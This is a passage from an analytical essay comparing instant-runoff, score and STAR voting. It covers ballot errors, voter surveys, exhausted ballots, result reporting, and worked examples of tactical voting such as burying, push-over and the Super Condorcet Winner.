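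Both sides could be right about the numbers, since ten times a very small rate may still be small, but even a small rate can decide a close race. Delemazure and Peters cite a 2021 city council election in Portland, Maine, in which a different rule for overvotes would have changed the winner.

Campaigners for score voting sometimes confuse ballots that contain mistakes with ballots that are rejected. bternarytau gives spoilage rates of 1–4% for choose-one ballots, 0–2% for rated ballots and 4–9% for ranked ones. The figure for ranked ballots is far above the rejection rates in Ireland or Scotland, and is closer to Pettigrew and Radley's figure for ballots with any mistake. Rated ballots still have an advantage, because they allow ties and so can't produce the usual kind of overvote. A ranked ballot that allowed ties would have the same advantage.

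### Ease, speed and liking

Exit polls consistently find that voters call ranking easy, but supporters of ranking often pay for these polls. After New York City's first ranked primaries, in June 2021, 95% of voters in an Edison Research poll said the ballot was simple to complete. Common Cause New York and Rank the Vote NYC, which both promoted the new system, commissioned the poll. Alaskans for Better Elections, the group behind Alaska's system, reported that 85% of voters polled there after the August 2022 special election called ranking simple. Neither poll shows how many respondents had filled in the ballot correctly or would have called a choose-one ballot simple too.

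In *Voter Satisfaction with Ranked Choice Voting*, Barkley (2025) gave a mock ballot with five candidates from 2024 to 923 eligible voters, recruited online with a gift card lottery. One group chose a single candidate, and five groups ranked the candidates on ballots with different layouts and instructions. Almost 80% of all respondents found their method somewhat or extremely easy. Voters rated the single-choice ballot easier than every ranked ballot except one on which people ranked by hand, but only the ranked ballot with minimal instructions was more confusing than the single-choice ballot. It was also the only one that significantly lowered voters' confidence that their vote would count correctly. So almost any ballot would get a high score for ease in an exit poll, and clear instructions matter about as much as the choice of method.

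In a Center for Civic Design test published in January 2026, 11 participants in Connecticut and Pennsylvania voted for three council seats on ranked, cumulative and approval ballots. All four errors, three of them overvotes, occurred on the ranked ballot. Yet most participants liked that ballot best, because it made them think and let them express more. They liked the approval ballot least. The test was too small to establish an error rate and did not include a star ballot.

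An earlier round of the same work, the Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design research* (2025), tested ballots on 24 New Yorkers, about half of whom had voted in that June's ranked primary. Most recognized the ranked ballots and felt comfortable with them, though one said, "I'm totally baffled by RCV." The unfamiliar approval and cumulative ballots raised doubts about legitimacy, and one participant said that an approval ballot seemed "more like a survey than an election." The five-star ballot could raise the same doubts, since its selling point is that people know it from surveys.

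The best comparison of how long different ballots take comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. For *Participatory Budgeting Design for the Real World* (2023), Fairstein, Benadè and Gal recruited 1,800 people online and asked each to choose among projects using one of six ballot formats. Ranking projects by value for money took longest, followed by assigning points and approving every project above a set value. The researchers took this as evidence that asking voters for numerical values is generally not feasible. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023), a survey of the field, gives a milder account of the same experiment. It reports that all the formats took a similar time except ranking by value for money, and that approving up to five projects did best by a small margin. Projects such as parks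 and bus lanes are also probably harder to score than politicians, so the experiment is only modest evidence against the star ballot.

Surveys that let people try several voting methods find little difference in how much they like ranking and scoring. André Blais, Carolina Plescia and Semra Sevi describe two of them in New America's *Choosing to “Vote As Usual”*. One used the real candidates of the 2020 Democratic primaries, and the other used invented candidates and a national sample. Respondents voted on choose-one, approval, ranked and 0–5 score ballots, in random order, and rated each method from 0 to 10. The researchers rescaled each person's four ratings to add up to 10, so an average method would score 2.5. The choose-one ballot averaged 3.36 in the first survey and 3.08 in the second. The other three together averaged 2.22 and 2.31 in the two surveys, with little difference among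 them. More than 60% of respondents picked choose-one as their favorite, and fewer than 20% picked any of the others.

The score ballot was the most expressive of the four, but voters did not like it best, so they apparently did not value expression above all. A taste for simplicity does not explain the result either, since support for the choose-one ballot was unrelated to education. Support for that ballot rose strongly with age, and people who had used ranked ballots rated ranking higher. The researchers concluded that voters mostly prefer what they know. New America paid for the data collection, with support from Arnold Ventures.

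In a 2020 national survey, Anthony, Kimball and colleagues found that a short explanation of how votes transfer did not make people like IRV more. Large majorities of white, Black, Latino and Asian American respondents still preferred the choose-one ballot, although white respondents rated ranking lower than the other three groups did. If voters come to like a method by using it, IRV's head start in American elections gives it an advantage unrelated to the merits of its ballot.

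### Ballots that run out

A voter can fill in a ranked ballot correctly and still have it drop out of the count, either because they stopped early or because they ran out of ranks. Santucci (2021), in *Variants of Ranked‐Choice Voting from a Strategic Perspective*, attributes stopping early, or truncation, to indifference, protest, and the failure of party leaders to agree on likely winners, and judges that "most truncation is innocuous." Campaigns also contribute. Delemazure and Peters note that most campaigns in New York City ask supporters to rank their candidate first and give no advice on the other ranks.

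The share of exhausted ballots can be large. The Equal Vote Coalition cites a study by Craig Burnett and Vladimir Kogan, which found that between 9.6% and 27.1% of ballots were exhausted in four elections. It also cites an analysis of 98 elections from 2006 to 2019, in which an average of 10.8% of ballots were exhausted by the final round. That analysis drew on research by the Maine Policy Institute, which opposes IRV.

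These figures don't show whether the missing preferences would have changed the winner. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) examined this in 110 elections: 54 New York City primaries from 2021, 52 Alaska contests from 2024 and four multi-seat council races in Portland, Oregon. The researchers completed the exhausted ballots using several models of what voters might have preferred, and found a likely effect on the result in only three elections. Most of the elections were not close, so exhaustion had little chance of changing the result. The study's figures imply that the average margin of victory was about 20 percentage points in New York and 16 in Alaska.

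Exhausted ballots, those that ranked neither finalist, could have changed the result of New York's 2021 Democratic primary for mayor. In the official count, Eric Adams beat Kathryn Garcia in the eighth round by 7,197 votes, 404,513 to 397,316, with 140,202 ballots exhausted. Adams had 50.4% of the ballots still in the count and 43% of those cast. Garcia would have won if the exhausted ballots had counted and about 53% of them had gone to her.

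Exhausted ballots could plausibly have changed the result. When Maya Wiley was eliminated in the seventh round, 130,384 of her ballots passed to Garcia and 49,856 to Adams (72 to 28). Another 74,488 ranked neither and were exhausted. If those had split the same way, Garcia would have gained about 33,000 votes on Adams and won, unless the ballots exhausted in earlier rounds had favored Adams by about 70 to 30. Nobody can know how they would have split, because voters who ranked neither may have disliked both, known little about either, or used all five ranks on other candidates.

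STAR also has ballots that don't count in the final round. A voter who gave Wiley five stars and everyone else zero would have had no say between Adams and Garcia. STAR does remove the shortage of ranks, since a voter can score all 13 candidates, though some would have to share a score.

### Understanding and reporting the count

Voters can use a ballot without knowing how officials count it. The Center for Civic Design's *What we've learned about designing for new voting methods* reports that voters first want to know how to mark the ballot, and that broad interest in how votes are counted often comes after the election. When the center's 11 participants tried to match ballots to descriptions of the count, just half succeeded, some of them only by assuming that a complicated ballot must have a complicated count. The ranked ballot's description covered a multi-seat count, which is harder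 to follow than IRV.

Score voting has the easiest count to explain, because officials only add up the points. STAR's runoff can make its results look odd. In the earlier example where a majority's favorite loses under score voting, that candidate wins under STAR with far fewer stars than the other finalist. IRV results can also look odd when the leader in first choices loses after transfers. None of the experiments described here tested whether voters understand STAR's two steps, so there is little evidence for its supporters' claim that the count is fairly simple.

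*Simpler Than You Think* concedes that IRV results are hard to read. New York's official eight-round table for the mayoral primary doesn't show how close Wiley, who was second in first choices, came to winning. As a remedy, the researchers calculated the smallest number of extra ballots that would have made each candidate the winner, which gives one figure per candidate, much like the margins in a choose-one election. Among candidates with a realistic chance, the order of elimination matched the order of those figures in 104 of 106 single-winner contests. When they included candidates further from winning, the two orders matched fully in 92. A results page could therefore be simple, but producing it takes special software and a record of every ballot.

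Local reporting is the clearest practical difference between the methods. Suppose the 100-voter electorate lives in two precincts, and each runs its own IRV count:

| Precinct | First choices for L | First choices for M | First choices for R | IRV result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 25 | 14 | 12 | M beats L, 26 to 25 |
| East | 12 | 13 | 24 | M beats R, 25 to 24 |
| Whole city | 37 | 27 | 36 | L beats R, 51 to 49 |

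Under instant-runoff voting, M wins both precincts but loses the city. R has the fewest first choices in West and L has the fewest in East, so M survives the first round in each. Citywide, M has the fewest first choices and is eliminated first. Under score voting, West would report 144 points for M and East 137, which add up to M's city total of 281.

The Equal Vote Coalition argues that central counting makes IRV more vulnerable to fraud and is a major logistical challenge. The amount of data is manageable, though. Voters in New York's mayoral primary could have ranked the candidates in 173,485 different ways, but a precinct with 800 voters can produce at most 800 different rankings, which a computer can send as a small file.

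The greater burden is on outsiders who want to check the result. A reporter or party observer could add up the precinct reports from a score or STAR election with a spreadsheet, but for IRV they would need the individual ballot records and a program to count them. Alaska and San Francisco publish those records, but the Equal Vote Coalition says officials have not published full data for most IRV elections.

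## Tactical voting under score and STAR voting

Few people spoil a score ballot, but working out which scores will help them most is harder. Under score voting, informed voters do have the advantage that Penrose and Richie expected. STAR's runoff removes some of that advantage but allows tactics that score voting does not.

### Why a well-informed score voter exaggerates

A single ballot changes the result only if the two leading candidates are almost tied. Its chance of turning a win for B into a win for A is roughly proportional to the gap between their scores, so a five-point gap is five times as likely to matter as a one-point gap. Let s be the score a voter gives a candidate, u how much the voter likes that candidate, and p(A,B) the chance that A and B are in a close race for first place. The expected benefit of the ballot is proportional to the sum, over every pair of candidates, of

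p(A,B) × (s(A) − s(B)) × (u(A) − u(B))

Collecting the terms that contain A's score gives

s(A) × [p(A,B) × (u(A) − u(B)) + p(A,C) × (u(A) − u(C)) + …]

The bracket does not depend on the scores. If it is positive, each extra point for A helps as much as the one before, so the voter should give A the maximum. If it is negative, the voter should give A zero. A middle score is optimal only when the bracket is zero, in which case all scores for A are equally good.

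Smith (2009), in *Range voting optimal strategy theorem*, gave a simple rule for tactical score voting, which he traced to work on approval voting from the late 1970s and early 1980s. If the chance of a tie between two candidates is proportional to the product of their chances of winning, the voter should give top marks to every candidate they like better than the expected result and zero to the rest. The expected result is the average of the voter's utilities, weighted by each candidate's chance of winning.

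Shentrup (2008), in *Range Voting "threshhold strategy" made easy*, applied the rule to that year's Democratic presidential primary. On a scale of 0 to 10, the example voter values Barack Obama at 8, John Edwards at 1 and Hillary Clinton at 0, and estimates their chances of winning at 45%, 12% and 43%. The winner's expected value to this voter is 0.45 × 8 + 0.12 × 1 = 3.72. The voter therefore gives a 10 to Obama and to Dennis Kucinich, whom they value at 5, and a 0 to Joe Biden, whom they value at 3.

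In the 100-voter electorate, L's supporters value M at 2. By Smith's rule, they should give M a 5 if R is more than one and a half times as likely to win as L, and otherwise a 0. M's chances make no difference. An L supporter who knows nothing about the race treats every candidate as equally likely to win, and so gives M a 0.

This kind of exaggeration rarely requires a voter to misstate the order of the candidates. With three or fewer candidates, it never does, according to *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style*, a page on Smith's website. The Equal Vote Coalition makes the same claim for score and approval voting in general, which is too strong. The economist Robert Weber gives a counterexample in *Approval Voting*. Suppose a voter prefers four candidates in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and is sure that any close race will be either between 1 and 2 or between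 3 and 4. The voter should support 1 and 3 but not 2 and 4, even though they prefer 2 to 3. Few real elections would give a voter such expectations.

### When everyone exaggerates

If all voters follow this logic, the scores between 0 and 5 go unused. Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove that in large elections score voting is then equivalent to approval voting. They use the voting equilibrium from Myerson and Weber (1993), *A Theory of Voting Equilibria*, in which voters cast the ballots that serve them best given which races they expect to be close, and the results match those expectations. Each equilibrium under one system has a counterpart under the other with the same likely winners.

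The proof replaces moderate ballots with extreme ones. Five ballots of 5, 2, 0 add up to the same totals as two of 5, 5, 0 and three of 5, 0, 0. The value of the moderate ballot to a voter is a weighted average of the values of the two extreme ballots, so if the moderate ballot is a voter's best choice, both extreme ballots must be equally good. Replacing the moderate ballots therefore changes neither the totals nor other voters' incentives. The argument holds for any finite scale, so a 0–100 ballot would not avoid the result.

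Voters in a small election, such as a committee vote, might have tactical reasons to use the middle of the scale, though voters in a city election would not. Nuñez and Laslier construct an election with seven voters and scores from 0 to 2, in which two voters cannot predict how a third will vote. Each of the two gets an average utility of 1.11 by giving their second choice 1 point, compared with 1 for giving it either 0 or 2.

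Score voting can still elect good winners when voters stop using the middle scores. Laslier (2006), in *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, studies voters who share a forecast of who will finish first and second. Their best approval ballot supports everyone they prefer to the expected winner, and supports the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. If the results confirm the forecast, the winner is approved by the voters who prefer the winner to the runner-up. The runner-up is approved by the rest, who must be less than half. Any other candidate is approved by the voters who prefer that candidate to the winner, and this share is smaller still. The winner therefore beats every other candidate one on one, and is the Condorcet winner.

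If the 100 voters expect M to win and L to come second, L's supporters mark only L, R's supporters mark R and M, and M's supporters mark only M. M gets 63 marks, L 37 and R 36, which matches the forecast.

This depends on voters trusting the forecast. If they think L and R are equally likely to win, then under Smith's rule all 73 supporters of L and R give M nothing. M's own supporters give nothing to their second choices, so the totals are L 185, R 180 and M 135, and M finishes last, much as under IRV. In Laslier's model, L's small lead would prevent this. Even a small lead in a huge electorate makes a tie between L and M far more likely than one between R and M, so R's supporters would give M full marks. Real polls can't reliably separate two candidates that close, so whether tactical score voting elects the compromise candidate depends on how much voters know about the race.

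### When only one side exaggerates

Exaggeration is a bigger problem when only one group does it. Suppose 55 voters give B 5 and A 3, the other 45 give A 5 and B 3, and everyone gives a third candidate 0. B wins under score voting by 410 to 390. If A's supporters cut B to 0 while B's supporters stay honest, A wins by 390 to 275, although most voters prefer B. If both sides exaggerate, B wins again by 275 to 225. In an online explainer, Jameson Quinn describes the effect of one-sided exaggeration as a difference in voting power and calls it a potential weakness of score voting.

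STAR corrects this example. A and B both reach the runoff, where B wins 55 to 45 whatever the size of the gaps.

STAR's protection against one-sided tactical voting fails if the tactic keeps one of the two candidates out of the runoff. Warren Smith, who admits to being biased against STAR, makes this point in *STAR voting* (2018). He also reported that in about 20 years of looking he had seen no evidence that one side in real elections is more tactical than the other. That is a reason to doubt how much the protection matters, though a campaign could easily create such an imbalance by telling its supporters how to score.

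In the 100-voter electorate, if L's supporters cut M's score from 2 to 0, score voting elects L by 213 points to 207. STAR still elects M, but M reaches the runoff by only one point.

R's supporters can stop the tactic if they expect it. Under score voting, M passes L if seven of them give M a 3 instead of a 2, and they have good reason to, because L is their last choice.

### Why STAR rewards keeping candidates apart

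A ballot of 5, 5, 0 is often the strongest under score voting, but under STAR it gives the voter no say in the runoff if the first two candidates are the finalists. Lowering one of them to 4 takes only one point from that candidate in the scoring round and gives the voter a full vote between them in the runoff. Similarly, scoring the less disliked of two rivals 1 instead of 0 gives the voter a vote if both reach the runoff.

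A well-informed STAR voter therefore exaggerates less than a score voter. Wolk and colleagues model such voters as trying to balance using 5s and 0s, which gives them more influence in the scoring round, with giving serious contenders different scores. Someone whose sincere ballot is 5, 3, 2, 0 might cast 5, 4, 1, 0, which exaggerates the gap in the middle but keeps the order. In their simulations, voters have only a weak incentive to do even this.

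The STAR Voting campaign acknowledges an exception to the advice to give candidates different scores. It says that a voter may do better to give a strongly disliked candidate a 0 instead of a 1 if the other disliked candidates have no chance. A 1 would add a point to that candidate's total, and the voter is unlikely to need the runoff vote it provides against candidates scored 0.

Giving the front-runners different scores can also hurt a compromise candidate. In an example from Smith, 51 voters score the candidates A 5, C 4, B 0, and 49 score them B 5, C 4, A 0. C would win under score voting, with 400 points to A's 255 and B's 245. Under STAR, A beats C in the runoff by 51 to 49. If A's supporters like C just as much but gave A the only 5 because they expected a fight between A and B, they are no better off with A, while the other 49 voters get a candidate they scored 0 instead of one they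 scored 4. Smith worries that habits like this could keep two parties dominant, though he notes that the problem disappears in his example if a fourth candidate similar to C also runs.

STAR can also reward a voter for abandoning a favorite. Smith gives an election in which 15 people have already voted:

| Voters | H | F | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
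| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 37 | 36 |

A sixteenth voter likes F best, S second and H least. An honest ballot of F 5, S 4, H 0 sends F to the runoff, where H wins 9 to 7. A ballot of S 5, F 0, H 0 sends S instead, and S beats H 9 to 7. To choose the second ballot for this reason, the voter has to know that F and S are one point apart, that F would lose to H and that S would win. This fits the campaign's defense that such cases arise only in near ties that voters could not predict, at least when one voter acts alone.

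### Burying the compromise candidate

FairVote's more serious charge is that STAR rewards burying, or scoring a strong rival below candidates the voter likes less. L's supporters in the 100-voter electorate can do this by giving 5 to L, 1 to R, their last choice, and 0 to M, their second choice. R then has 243 points, L 213 and M 207. M misses the runoff, and L beats R by 51 to 49, so L wins instead of M.

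The tactic backfires if M is a little stronger than L's supporters expect. Suppose R's supporters had given M 4 points instead of 2. M would have 279 points, R 243 and L 213, so the finalists would be M and R. L's 37 supporters scored R above M, so their ballots would all count for R, who would win by 73 to 27. Honest ballots would have elected M, so the tactic would have given L's supporters their last choice. The same thing happens if only seven of R's 36 supporters give M a 3 instead of a 2.

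The tactic also needs almost everyone on L's side to take part:

| L supporters who bury M | L | M | R | Finalists | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 213 | 281 | 206 | M and L | M, 63 to 37 |
| 10 | 213 | 261 | 216 | M and R | M, 54 to 46 |
| 20 | 213 | 241 | 226 | M and R | R, 56 to 44 |
| All 37 | 213 | 207 | 243 | R and L | L, 51 to 49 |

L wins only if at least 35 of the 37 voters bury M. If between 15 and 34 do, R wins. Under score voting, electing L also takes 35 voters cutting M to zero, but if fewer do, M wins, so a failed attempt leaves them no worse off.

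Much of the risk of burying M comes from using one ballot for both steps. If the runoff were a separate election held later, as in St. Louis, L's supporters could bury M in the first round and then vote for M if M and R became the finalists. Smith prefers a separate runoff because voters have no reason to lie when only two candidates are left, but it would also make burying in the first round safer.

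### The Macron example

Penrose and Richie illustrated burying with the French presidential election of 2017. Emmanuel Macron led the first round with 24% of the vote, and polls showed him beating every rival one on one. (They counted five candidates with between 19% and 25%, but there were four: Macron, Marine Le Pen, François Fillon and Jean-Luc Mélenchon.) They argued that under STAR, supporters of any other candidate should have given Macron no points if they wanted their favorite to have a chance. A Mélenchon supporter would give Mélenchon 5, Macron 0, and 4 to each of the others who might finish ahead of Macron. If the supporters of all Macron's main rivals did the same, he would not come close to the runoff.

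The arithmetic supports that last claim. Suppose there are 24 supporters of Macron, 21 of Le Pen, 20 of Fillon and 20 of Mélenchon, with no minor candidates. If Macron's supporters score only him and everyone else follows the tactic, Macron gets 120 points, Le Pen 265, and Fillon and Mélenchon 264 each.

It also shows why most of these voters would regret the tactic. If Fillon wins the tie for second place, Le Pen beats him by 21 to 20. Mélenchon's supporters gave both finalists a 4 and Macron's gave both a 0, so neither group affects the result. Mélenchon's left-wing supporters would have helped replace Macron with a far-right candidate. Penrose and Richie noticed that such ballots would not count in the runoff, but treated this as a further fault of STAR. The Equal Vote Coalition (2018) replied that a ballot that makes no sense in the runoff is not good tactics.

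The coalition developed its answer in *Strategic STAR Voting?*, which argues that if several groups had buried Macron, all but one would have got a worse result than from voting honestly. It adds that voters have reason to bury their second choice only if they believe that their favorite will reach the runoff, would beat a less-liked opponent there, and might lose to the second choice. The coalition thinks nobody who believes their favorite might lose to the second choice can be confident that the favorite will reach the runoff.

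That is usually good advice, but not a proof. L is second on honest scores, would lose to M and would beat R, so L's supporters could correctly hold all three beliefs. They should still hesitate, because the points they give R can push L out of the runoff. The Equal Vote Coalition also claimed that a group that stays honest while its opponents bury the compromise candidate gains an advantage. R's supporters do gain if they gave M 4 points, but if they gave M their original honest score of 2, L wins, which is their last choice. The result depends on a few points, which L's supporters could not know in advance.

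FairVote revised its statement in July 2018 but kept the burying argument. The Equal Vote Coalition objected that neither of the two cases FairVote relied on involved STAR. The French case shows that widespread burying could defeat a Condorcet winner, but not that voters would do it, since most of the voters needed to make it work would be worse off as a result.

### The chicken dilemma

Two allied groups face a different problem when together they outnumber a common opponent. In Quinn's example, the allied groups have 25% and 30% of the voters, and the opponent has 45%. Here the allies' candidates are called A and B, and the opponent C. Each allied group can be generous and give the other's candidate 4 points, or stingy and give 1. Both give C nothing, and C's supporters give points only to C.

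| Stingy groups | A | B | C | Score voting winner | STAR winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 245 | 250 | 225 | B | B |
| A's supporters only | 245 | 175 | 225 | A | A |
| B's supporters only | 155 | 250 | 225 | B | B |
| Both | 155 | 175 | 225 | C | B |

Under score voting, A's supporters can elect A by giving B low scores while B's supporters give A high scores. If both groups give the other's candidate low scores, C wins, although 55% of voters like C least. This is called the chicken dilemma, after the game in which two drivers head toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve.

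Quinn says STAR's runoff resolves the dilemma. In this version, the runoff keeps C from winning when both groups are stingy, but it still rewards stinginess. When both groups are stingy, B and C are the finalists, and B wins 55 to 45 because A's supporters all gave B one more point than C. A's supporters can still take the election from B if B's supporters are generous. B's supporters can safely prevent this by being stingy too, as long as each group gives the other's candidate at least one point. If both groups gave each other's candidate zero instead, C would beat B in the runoff 45 to 30.

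Approval voting reduces the danger compared with choose-one voting, but doesn't remove it. Weber reports an example, worked out with Roger Myerson, in which two allied groups each have 30% of the voters and their opponent has 40%. Each allied voter values their own group's candidate at 10 and the other allied candidate at 9. Under choose-one voting, the opponent can win in a stable equilibrium because the allies split their votes. Under approval voting, two of the three equilibria elect an allied candidate. In the third, a third of the allied voters approve of both allied candidates, and all three candidates tie at 40%.

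### Is exaggeration dishonest?

The Equal Vote Coalition sorts tactical ballots by how harmful they are. The worst deny the favorite full support, the next misstate the order of the candidates, and the mildest keep the order but exaggerate the amount of support. The Coalition says the mildest kind "isn't actually a dishonest vote" compared with the others. Laslier uses a similar standard for approval voting, calling a ballot sincere if it never approves one candidate while leaving out another the voter prefers.

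By these definitions, nearly all the exaggeration described here is sincere. The political scientist Richard Niemi drew the opposite lesson in 1984, as Laslier recounts. Niemi wrote that because approval voting offers each voter several sincere ballots, it "almost begs the voter to think and behave strategically". Even a voter who wants only to give an honest opinion has to decide how many candidates to approve, and the best choice depends on the polls.

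Calling exaggeration honest also weakens the case for score ballots, which collect more information than rankings only if voters use the middle of the scale. Supporters of scoring can reasonably excuse exaggeration, but they cannot also rely on middle scores to identify the best winner.

Nor does keeping the order make a tactic harmless. Smith describes a STAR election with 29 voters:

| Voters | A | B | C |
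|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 53 | 69 | 52 |

A beats B in the runoff by 17 to 12. If one of B's supporters raises C's score from 1 to 3, C has 54 points and replaces A in the runoff, which B wins by 21 to 8. This is a push-over, because B's supporter helps a weaker opponent into the runoff. The ballot still ranks B, C and A in the voter's true order, so nobody could tell from it that the 3 was tactical.

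## Tactical voting under instant-runoff voting

IRV ignores a voter's lower choices until the higher ones are eliminated, which prevents most of the tactics available to score and STAR voters. Burying, for example, can work under STAR because every score counts from the start. The two tactics that remain under IRV are favorite betrayal and the push-over, which under IRV means ranking a weak opponent first so that the voter's favorite faces that opponent in the final round.

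### Why burying and bullet voting fail

IRV counts a voter's lower choices only after their higher choices have been eliminated. This gives IRV its later-no-harm guarantee and means that rearranging or erasing lower choices cannot make a higher choice win. For this reason, Green-Armytage (2013) concludes in *Strategic Voting and Nomination* that IRV is immune to burying.

In the 100-voter electorate, R's 36 supporters have the most reason to vote tactically because their last choice, L, wins. But marking only R, or swapping L and M below R, would not change any round of the count.

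Bullet voting can also hurt the voter, because the ballot stops counting once its only candidate is eliminated. In the first section, three of M's supporters let R beat L by marking only M. In rare cases bullet voting helps, as in the earlier election where two voters did better by marking only A than by also ranking B. But A lost either way, and those voters could have had the same result by ranking C second.

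### Abandoning a favorite

Favorite betrayal, the tactic from the earlier example, does work for R's supporters. If five of them rank M first, M has 32 votes to R's 31, R is eliminated, and M beats L. At least five must switch, because k switches give M 27 + k votes and leave R with 36 − k.

A failed attempt leaves them no worse off. If only four switch, M has 31 votes and R has 32. M is eliminated, the four ballots return to their second choice, R, and L still wins by 51 to 49. Burying M under STAR was riskier, because L's supporters could elect R, their last choice, if too few of them joined in.

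L's supporters have no safe reply to the five. To eliminate M instead of R, two of them would have to rank R first, making the first choices L 35, R 33 and M 32. M's ballots would then pass 14 to L and 18 to R, and R would win by 51 to 49, giving L's supporters their last choice instead of their second.

The five can also make their own favorite lose by voting tactically. Suppose two of the 14 voters who ranked M, L, R had ranked M, R, L instead. The first choices are still L 37, R 36 and M 27, but M's ballots now split 12 to L and 15 to R, so R would win 51 to 49 if everyone voted sincerely. If five of R's supporters still rank M first because they expect R to lose, R is eliminated and M wins.

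### What the voter has to know

The two electorates look identical in a poll that asks only for first choices. To choose the right ballot, R's supporters have to predict whether M will finish third if they vote sincerely, whether R would then lose to L, and whether M would beat L. The last two predictions require head-to-head polls or polls that collect full rankings.

How sure they need to be depends on how much they like M. A ballot of M, R, L passes to R if M goes out, so it can hurt R only by causing R to go out instead of M. When it does, the voter exchanges a final between R and L for one between M and L. Let p be R's chance of beating L, q be M's chance of beating L, and v be how much the voter likes M, on a scale where R is worth 1 and L is worth 0. The sincere ballot is then worth p and the tactical one q × v, so the voter should abandon R only if

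p < q × v

R's supporters score M at 2 out of 5, so v is 0.4, and M is almost certain to beat L. They should therefore rank M first only if R has less than a 40% chance against L. In a race as close as 51 to 49, voters relying on a poll would give R nearly an even chance, so most of R's supporters would do better to vote sincerely. A supporter who scored M at 4 should rank M first unless R's chance was above 80%.

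Ranking a compromise candidate above a favorite is most attractive when the favorite has many first choices but clearly cannot win a final. In Alaska's 2022 special election, for example, 2,582 of Palin's supporters could have elected Begich by ranking him first. Every center squeeze creates such an opportunity. If everyone ranks all the candidates and IRV does not elect the Condorcet winner, a majority prefers that candidate to the actual winner and can elect that candidate with first-place rankings.

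### Helping a weak opponent

A push-over needs a different kind of electorate, in which the favorite has first choices to spare. Suppose 100 people vote like this:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 42 | L, M, R |
| 28 | R, M, L |
| 20 | M, L, R |
| 10 | M, R, L |

If everyone votes sincerely, R has the fewest first choices and is eliminated. R's ballots transfer to M, who beats L by 58 to 42. L would have beaten R by 62 to 38, so L's supporters would rather face R in the final round. If three of them rank R first, the first-choice count becomes L 39, R 31 and M 30. M is then eliminated, and L beats R by 59 to 41.

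The example also shows that IRV is not monotonic, meaning a candidate can lose by gaining support. If the three tactical ballots had been sincere rankings of R, L, M, L would have won with 39 first choices. If those three voters had then come to like L best and ranked L first, L would have lost with 42.

L's supporters have to get the number right:

| L supporters who rank R first | Eliminated first | Winner |
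|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | R | M |
| 3 to 11 | M | L |
| 13 to 21 | L | M |
| 23 or more | R wins with a majority of first choices | R |

(Two, 12 and 22 produce ties.) The tactical ballots still count for R in the final, so each one takes a vote from L and gives it to R. This limits the push-over tactic more under IRV than in a runoff held on a separate day, when L's supporters could switch back to L.

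Green-Armytage's simulations include a simple tactic in which everyone who prefers a challenger to the sincere winner puts the challenger first and the winner last. Among the elections that some group could manipulate under IRV, this tactic succeeded in 60% to 77%, depending on where the voters' preferences came from. Under the other methods in the study, apart from the two-round runoff, it succeeded in more than 90% of manipulable elections. Green-Armytage suggests that many of the remaining IRV cases need a push-over.

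### The Super Condorcet Winner

An election is open to coalitional manipulation if a group of voters could elect someone they all prefer to the sincere winner by changing their ballots while everyone else votes sincerely. The 100-voter electorate is open to it because R's supporters can elect M. Researchers have repeatedly found that IRV resists such manipulation well, which is surprising because IRV is not monotonic and can fail to elect a Condorcet winner.

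An explanation comes from Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*. It depends on a stronger version of the Condorcet winner, called the Super Condorcet Winner. Take any group K of two or more candidates that includes candidate c, and imagine that only they are running. Candidate c is a Super Condorcet Winner if, for every such group,

(voters who rank c highest among the candidates in K) > n / |K|

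where n is the number of voters and |K| is the number of candidates in the group. With two candidates c needs more than half the first choices, with three more than a third, with four more than a quarter, and so on. The requirement for pairs is the ordinary Condorcet condition.

A Super Condorcet Winner always wins a sincere IRV count, because nobody with an above-average number of votes can be in last place. A coalition cannot change this, and the proof takes only a few steps:

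1. Suppose a coalition elects d instead of c. Everyone in the coalition must prefer d to c.
2. At some point in the count c goes out. Call the candidates still in the race at the start of that round K. Since d goes on to win, d is in K.
3. More than n / |K| voters sincerely rank c highest among the candidates in K. They prefer c to d, so none of them is in the coalition, and their ballots still count for c in that round.
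4. At most n votes are shared among |K| candidates, so the candidate in last place has at most n / |K|. Since c has more than that, c cannot go out, which contradicts step 2.

The coalition cannot take away c's own votes, and it does not have enough votes to lift every other candidate above c.

In the 100-voter electorate, M meets the condition against both L and R but has only 27 first choices when all three are running. With 34 first choices and the same head-to-head victories, M would be safe. Green-Armytage had already proved a related result, that IRV elects a Condorcet winner who is the first choice of more than a third of the voters and that no coalition can prevent it. Montroll had 29% of the votes when Burlington's count was down to three candidates.

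### How often such a candidate exists

Durand looked for Super Condorcet Winners in two collections of rankings. One came from Netflix users' ratings of films and the other from real elections in data gathered by FairVote:

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Original sets of rankings | 2,243 | 162 |
| Sets after adding slightly altered copies | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| With a Condorcet winner | 99.30% | 99.98% |
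| With a Super Condorcet Winner | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| No coalition can manipulate IRV | 95.87% | 96.30% |

In these data, a Super Condorcet Winner exists in at least 98% of the elections in which IRV resists manipulation, though an election can resist manipulation without one.

The FairVote figure is based on 162 elections, each repeated about 62 times with small changes to make 10,044. Many voters ranked only some of the candidates, and random choices filled in the rest. One-sided contests also raise the percentage, because any candidate with a majority of first choices is automatically a Super Condorcet Winner. A close race among three strong candidates probably has less than a 96% chance of producing a Super Condorcet Winner.

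Durand also uses a simple model to show why Super Condorcet Winners are common. Each simulated voter adopts one reference ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. Among any k candidates that include the reference ranking's favorite, the expected share of voters who rank that favorite highest is θ + (1 − θ) / k, which exceeds 1 / k whenever θ is above zero. In a very large electorate the actual shares are close to the expected ones, so even a slight common preference for one candidate almost guarantees a Super Condorcet Winner. With five candidates, the choose-one ballot resists coalitions only if θ is above 23%, and a top-two runoff resists them only if θ is above 9%.

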